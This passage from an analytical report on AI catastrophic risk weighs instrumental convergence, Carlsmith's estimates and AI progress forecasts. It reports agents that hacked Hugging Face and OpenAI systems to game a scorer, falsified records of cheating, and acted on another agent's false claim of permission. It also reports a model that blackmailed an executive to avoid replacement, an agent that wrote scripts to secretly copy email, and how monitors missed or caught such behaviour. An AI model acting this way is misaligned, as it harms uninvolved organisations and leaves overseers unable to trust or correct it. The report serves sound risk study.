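But some of the other figures would change. Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty allowed for the progress researchers could make in fifty years, so it should rise if they have only ten. Power-seeking and disempowerment could become less likely, because systems that first appeared in 2034 would have only two years to do enormous damage and make the loss of human power permanent. However, if the systems' abilities grew very quickly in those two years, people would have less time to respond.

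The ten-year window barely affects incentives, since companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan. It doesn't affect the premise that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, because the loss would be just as bad in any year.

### Why different goals could call for the same means

A robot that fetches coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it did not value its own survival or dislike people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and access to other machines would likewise help with many tasks. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful.

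Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically in 2021 that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, the best one requires staying on in three cases out of four.

Thorstad objects that this kind of counting depends too much on how people describe the choices. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown outcome with 97 harmless ones, in which the machine counts different numbers of sheep. Sheep-counting then makes up 97 of the 100 outcomes, so a random ranking will usually put one of them first. If the theorem predicted real behaviour, developers could make AI safe with this trick. If a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting outcomes as much the same, counting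 outcomes does little to predict what it will do. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, especially as developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random.

Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Most people would benefit from more money but would not rob a bank, even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI would disempower humanity must therefore show that it would lack such restraints or that its other goals would outweigh them.

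*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more narrowly that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. One plausible reason is that an unbeatable agent, unlike a weak one, does not have to consider how others would react to a grab for power.

Simple AI systems have learned the wrong goals. Thorstad cites a program that developers rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would make comparable mistakes about human values, because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible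 moral reasons. But a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it will act after days of failing at a difficult task. Training away bad behaviour is also risky. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

### The case for expecting catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human extinction is the expected result if anyone uses anything like present methods to build AI far more capable than people.

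Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and that nobody chooses or can read the resulting goals. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception and enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superhuman AI's goals to differ from its developers' intentions in equally unpredictable ways. They argue that very few of its possible goals would be best served by leaving people alive and in possession of the Earth's resources. Because such an AI could defeat humanity, they add, developers could not learn from their first serious mistake and try again.

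In Carlsmith's terms, they think superhuman AI would almost certainly be hard to align, seek power and disempower humanity. Assigning 95% to each of Carlsmith's last four premises gives an 81% chance of catastrophe once companies can build such systems and have reason to.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but Carlsmith notes that people deliberately steer the process that produces AI, which is an important difference. Developers can inspect a model's behaviour and retrain it. The argument also needs a sharp division between systems that people can still correct and systems they can't. If abilities grow gradually, developers may get years of practice on serious but survivable failures. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems would carry over to ones able to outwit their developers. Soares called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot to not make them smarter"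 (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*).

### What the agents did in July 2026

The attack grew out of behaviour that began in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training started leaving one another messages without authorisation. In July the company tested them on 898 hard hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

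Agents that were stuck began looking for help outside OpenAI. At Hugging Face, they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster (a large group of linked computers) on OpenAI's own network before the company started shutting down the tests on 19 July.

Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their findings were published in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the shared messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. Judging by the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic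 scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had the correct answers by cheating but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another hesitated to do real harm, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted that it had permission, which that agent had no authority to give. Others refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

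OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation in connection with the attack. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how far the intrusion went or whether the company's remedies would work, but they received about 1,300 complete records of what agents did and wrote, which are much better evidence of motive than a company's summary.

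### Other incidents and the companies' own ratings

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several other cases from 2026. In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between April and July, Claude models got into three organisations' systems, and in May a Gemini model broke into three companies. Many of these intrusions began during tests.

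OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident on 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many were probably trivial, so the number is a better indication of how often agents depart from instructions than of how much harm they do.

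In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed in internal tests to stay reliably within what it was authorised to do. The decision shows that tests can stop a faulty model from reaching the public, but also that two months after the attack OpenAI had still not solved the general problem.

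In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It kept that rating in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and again for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the latest rating.

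Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives no probability for its "low" rating. It bases the rating on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very probably have come to light. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for the second claim. The rating is also largely the developer's judgement of its own product. METR researchers reviewed this part of the assessment, but their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing from it.

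### Which premises the incidents support

The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can plan, cooperate and take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Hacking is also one of the abilities Carlsmith expected to confer power. The July attack therefore makes it more likely that the systems he had in mind are possible, although the agents involved may still fall well short of them.

The evidence on how hard it is to align AI is mixed. The agents lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even that might not be enough at the scale on which companies use agents. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a million comparable tasks would still produce a thousand break-ins. Ordinary office work should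 lead to break-ins much less often than an impossible hacking exercise, so the true number would probably be far smaller.

No incident so far has come close to Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is catastrophic by many definitions but below Carlsmith's threshold. The same article describes a run of outages in November at American companies and the aviation regulator that investigators traced to ordinary technical problems, though the outages had prompted speculation about superintelligence.

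Russell called the July attack a "significant" loss of control, which is fair, since agents held administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers. But the company regained control, and the known effects look like a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues use for severity and persistence. The incidents caused no lasting loss of control and no global harm, so they provide almost no direct evidence for disempowerment.

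The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score rather than power over people, which is reassuring in one way. But it is worrying that such a trivial aim led hundreds of them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Carlsmith warns that his method of multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can bias the result. People are often reluctant to call anything almost certain, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while ten give 35%, even if the longer list only splits the same story into smaller steps.

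People estimating the later premises also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy. If it is hard, the premises about alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who gave each premise its average probability, 50%, would calculate a 12.5% chance that all three are true. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the premises tend to be true together. Carlsmith's method accounts for this only if the person using it raises the later estimates enough.

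The total also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, companies might release dangerous systems by accident, or systems less capable than those Carlsmith describes might seek power. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

Judging the conclusion all at once is the opposite mistake, because it's easy to forget how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with only three premises, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, since he already knew the first answer. When he used low and high estimates for the original six premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. His argument is more useful for finding which premises people disagree about than for determining the probability.

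### Whether developers correct faults in time

A common objection is that developers will fix dangerous behaviour as it appears, as engineers do with other technologies. Carlsmith takes this seriously and expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that people have held back from some technologies, including human cloning.

Companies responded to the events of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and began requiring automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no particular incident had caused it.

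Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs in the weeks before the attack. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff who dealt with it did not understand why the messages mattered. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others, and by 8 July they were exchanging messages again.

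OpenAI later found that an earlier stage of training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, a plausible cause that it can now work on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether developers' fixes address such causes.

AI may speed up correction. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its current automated monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor had not been running on those tests. This is good evidence that better oversight could have prevented the attack, but OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident the company had already studied in detail, so the monitor might do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

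Developers also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, so that safety work can keep pace if AI speeds up the rest of AI research. But automated researchers need a measure of success to aim at, and the July agents spent days trying to fool the system that scored them. Automation should therefore be most useful where people can easily check the results. If an automated researcher claims to have found a way past a monitor, people can try the method, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a model has no hidden goals.

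Correction also requires people to notice failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Carlsmith describes one way that another warning might not come. Unlike the July agents, an agent with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because seeking power openly would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

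### Whether tests reveal stable goals

Another objection is that AI models may not have lasting goals, in which case their behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what they will do elsewhere. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models worked as agents at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In another, it did so in about 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and about 7% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

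Small changes in a test can also alter the results. Anthropic has warned that scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A single result is therefore poor evidence either that a model has a fixed tendency to seek power or that it is safe.

Carlsmith's argument requires only that a model seek power in some of the situations it encounters in use. An agent that behaves well in 999 situations but breaks into a hospital's network in the thousandth is still dangerous, whether or not it has a stable goal.

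Permanently disempowering humanity would be harder for AI agents without a common goal, because it would probably require many of them to work towards the same end for months or years. In July, the shared messages partly made up for the lack of one. Agents working on different exercises adopted one another's aims and continued work that others had begun. They also got in one another's way, ignored requests to stop, and sometimes refused to take part.

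## How soon AI could become capable enough

Researchers fear coups and takeovers that would require AI more capable than any released by late 2026. To judge how soon such AI could arrive, forecasters often start from the growth of the task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

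### How METR measures a task horizon

METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, which range from one second to 16 hours. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve relating success to task length. The curve amounts to

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even and the model succeeds half the time.

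The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope, b, of about 0.585, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would therefore succeed about 40% of the time on a task of nearly ten hours.

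The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, thinks 50% success is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. If the same curve held at 99%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be about seven seconds. The curve isn't trustworthy that far from the data, because a few faulty tasks could distort it, but Marcus is right that the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. That rate varies by use. An attacker who can try a hundred hospitals needs only a few successes, whereas a hospital that lets AI manage prescriptions needs it to be right nearly every time.

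### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

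Opus 4.5's figure rose from 4 hours 49 minutes when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. In March 2026, a correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the 2025 values in the table are probably a little high.

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. Published estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they start from different years. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update gives 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also put the doubling time at about four months. These estimates indicate that progress has sped up, but the fastest one covers the shortest period,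 so it rests on the fewest models.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that it fails, and the newest models fail very few. The human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, people had completed only 5 of its 31 long tasks under timed conditions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". So nobody can tell from this series whether progress sped up or slowed down after early 2026.

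### Extending the trend by hand

If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, after a year it reaches 16 × 2³ = 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches 16 × 2^(12/7), or about 53 hours. The same method gives the time until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time until the horizon is 2,000 hours |
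|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 275 hours | 1.7 years |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | About 53 hours | 4.1 years |

Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2027, mid-2028 or spring 2030, depending on which published doubling time is used. All three dates are well before 2036, so the ten-year claim depends less on the choice of doubling time than on whether the growth continues at all and whether METR's tasks resemble the work that would make AI dangerous.

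There are good reasons for doubt on the second point. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that the benchmark's tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents get in the way, and few tasks punish mistakes. An attack on a defended network differs from the tasks in all these respects, since the defenders respond and one careless command can give the attacker away. But the gains also appear in more dangerous tests, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone. Mythos Preview, the model with the longest horizon in the table, also did best in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

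Time horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found differences of more than a hundredfold, from an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests to about two minutes for operating ordinary computer programs. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that AI can handle long tasks in laboratory work or military planning. The length of a task also does not determine how dangerous it is. A skilled intruder might need only an hour to exploit a flaw in a water utility's login page, while a programmer might take a month to build a harmless accounting system.

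### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue much as before. Many people who expect very rapid progress think AI development will instead speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design its successors. Luisa Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round would leave people less time to check a model before it helps build the next.

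If AI speeds up AI research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly that research gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's abilities double in 12 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is 0.8, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, but abilities could still grow enormously within five years. If k is 1.1, because good ideas get scarcer faster than AI gets better at finding them, the tenth doubling takes more than two years. AI would be speeding up research in both cases, so evidence of a speed-up is not enough to tell which one is true.

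The companies' own measurements in 2026 suggest that AI is making a large and growing contribution to their research and development. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, as rated by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

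Measurements of code and tasks don't show how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which the company will have crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic found no such sustained doubling. Cunningham and colleagues also judged in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

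### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November, METR published evidence that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to combine many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

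METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power developers use to train models does not explain the change. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

One reason for caution is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Another is that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore be Anthropic catching up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors,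 so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing. People are also poor judges of such effects. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

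Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled overall pace of progress still implies a large gain for each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

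Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that research output rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her result is close to the staff's figure of twelve, but the agreement is not very strong evidence because it depends on the assumed square root. If output rose with the 0.7th power of labour, improving methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast would require only about four to five times the labour.

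Her more important point is that AI has to contribute more and more just to keep the pace at double, because Anthropic's human workforce is growing no faster than before. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, the pace rises again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

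People still drive the process. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This fits Cunningham and colleagues' judgement that the loop is not self-sustaining, but is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own August conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

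An experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public research project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a more modest picture. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already highly optimised. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real improvement. A 1% gain costs people about $2,500 in labour, so AI was cheaper than people only on small budgets. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, and a record this optimised is hard for anyone to improve.

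### Sixteen minutes of real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

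Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, the gap there would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold. Researchers may also save their hardest problems for AI as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. Even so, these are the best public data on real research tasks, and they are a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a 16-hour benchmark result can do two days of unsupervised work.

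Naam's figures and METR's assessment can both be right. A researcher who delegates dozens of short tasks a day and checks the results could work much faster, even if AI can rarely work unsupervised for an afternoon. METR says Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from this kind of assistance.

The gap would delay the dates above, but not necessarily past 2036. Growing from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 12.9 doublings. Starting from October 2026, AI would reach a working year of real research at 80% success in early 2031 if each doubling took four months, in spring 2034 if it took seven months, and in 2039 if it took a year. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This favours the later dates, but those four months are a short period from which to project a decade.

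Revenue provides a way to check AI progress without relying on benchmarks, since customers pay for work they find useful. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight-fold in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate like this even if no individual company's growth rate rose. If one company with $10 billion in revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with $1 billion grows ten-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of it.

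### The calls to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

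That month Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and other researchers issued a joint paper on the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. The estimate is significant because senior people at rival companies signed the paper alongside academics who don't profit from AI. But the company researchers may be drawing on the same internal trends, so their agreement does not amount to several independent forecasts.

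Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. He postponed Anthropic's next large training run, said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot verify the training run's original date and that Anthropic decides for itself which research the 14-day rule covers.

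The effect on timing would be small. During a six-week delay, a rival whose horizon doubles every four months would extend that horizon by about 27%. If Anthropic produced a new model every two months and each wait halted all its progress for 14 days, its pace would fall by about a fifth. The actual slowdown would be smaller because research with older models could continue. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every developer could substantially slow the feedback loop, since it might more than double the time between model generations.

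### Current forecasts

The forecasts below range from 2027 to 2050, but they don't all predict the same thing. The website Metaculus combines volunteers' predictions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Source | What it predicts | Conditions | Date |
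|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (November 2026) | Superintelligence | A naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025, since revised) | AI completes software tasks that take people over a year | A fast-takeoff scenario | End of 2027 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's internal trend continues | End of 2027 |
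| Jack Clark (May 2026) | AI builds its successor without human involvement | A personal estimate | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | A company target, with no probability | March 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | A fixed list of mental tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | The first general AI system | Harder tests, including a physical task | October 2032 |
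| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters (2026) | General AI | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2026) | General AI | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The experts' median date of 2050 for general AI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Their overall probability of general AI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

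Several forecasts also predate METR's November assessment. Cotra considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thinks it implies much earlier dates than most outside researchers had expected. Mowshowitz says even METR's team had not expected so much acceleration. Cotra and Mowshowitz already thought AI progress was dangerously fast, so their reactions are weaker evidence than a sceptic's change of mind would be.

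### What divides fast and slow forecasters

The largest disagreement is over whether progress compounds. Someone who thinks k is below one expects the time between generations to shrink, and the years after 2027 to bring far more progress than a straight extension of the trend. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress will slow when spending does. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so growth in staff and experiments may still have contributed.

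Forecasters also disagree about how reliable AI will be on long projects. If a month-long project consists of 20 one-day tasks and AI completes each with 80% probability, it completes all 20 only about 1% of the time unless someone catches the failures. Those who expect fast progress think AI will catch most of its own errors by testing its work and trying again. This is plausible where a test can show whether a program runs, but there is no such test for choosing which research question deserves a year of effort. Marcus adds that recent gains probably owe much to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which would help less outside programming. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, models with serious gaps can still write software and break into networks.

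Money and electricity could also limit progress. Developers improved their models quickly after 2024 partly by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If reinforcement learning initially cost 1% as much as the rest of training, a company could expand it a hundredfold and only double its total bill. Another hundredfold expansion would multiply the new bill by about 50. A developer that used one gigawatt of electricity and tripled its use every year would need 243 gigawatts after five years, about half of average US consumption today. Growth in computing power could sustain rapid progress for a few more years, but probably not until 2036. Forecasts of rapid progress into the 2030s therefore depend increasingly on better methods, and so on compounding.

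Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Metaculus's later question requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car, which helps explain why its date is four years after the one for "weakly general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate nearly all AI research and still fail that test because it was a mediocre negotiator or therapist. A person could therefore accept both Clark's 60% for 2028 and a median of 2050 for general AI, though it would be odd to expect a self-improving AI to need two more decades to learn those jobs. The ten-year claim doesn't depend on general AI, so forecasts of particular abilities, such as hacking defended networks or running a research programme, are more useful for assessing it.

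## How long harm would take to follow capability

If an AI model could help design a deadly virus, somebody would still have to gain access to the model, equip a laboratory, make the virus and release it before anyone was hurt. The lag between capability and harm could be days for some dangers and decades for others, so a forecast for 2036 requires estimates of both the lag and when the capability will arrive.

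### What takes up the time

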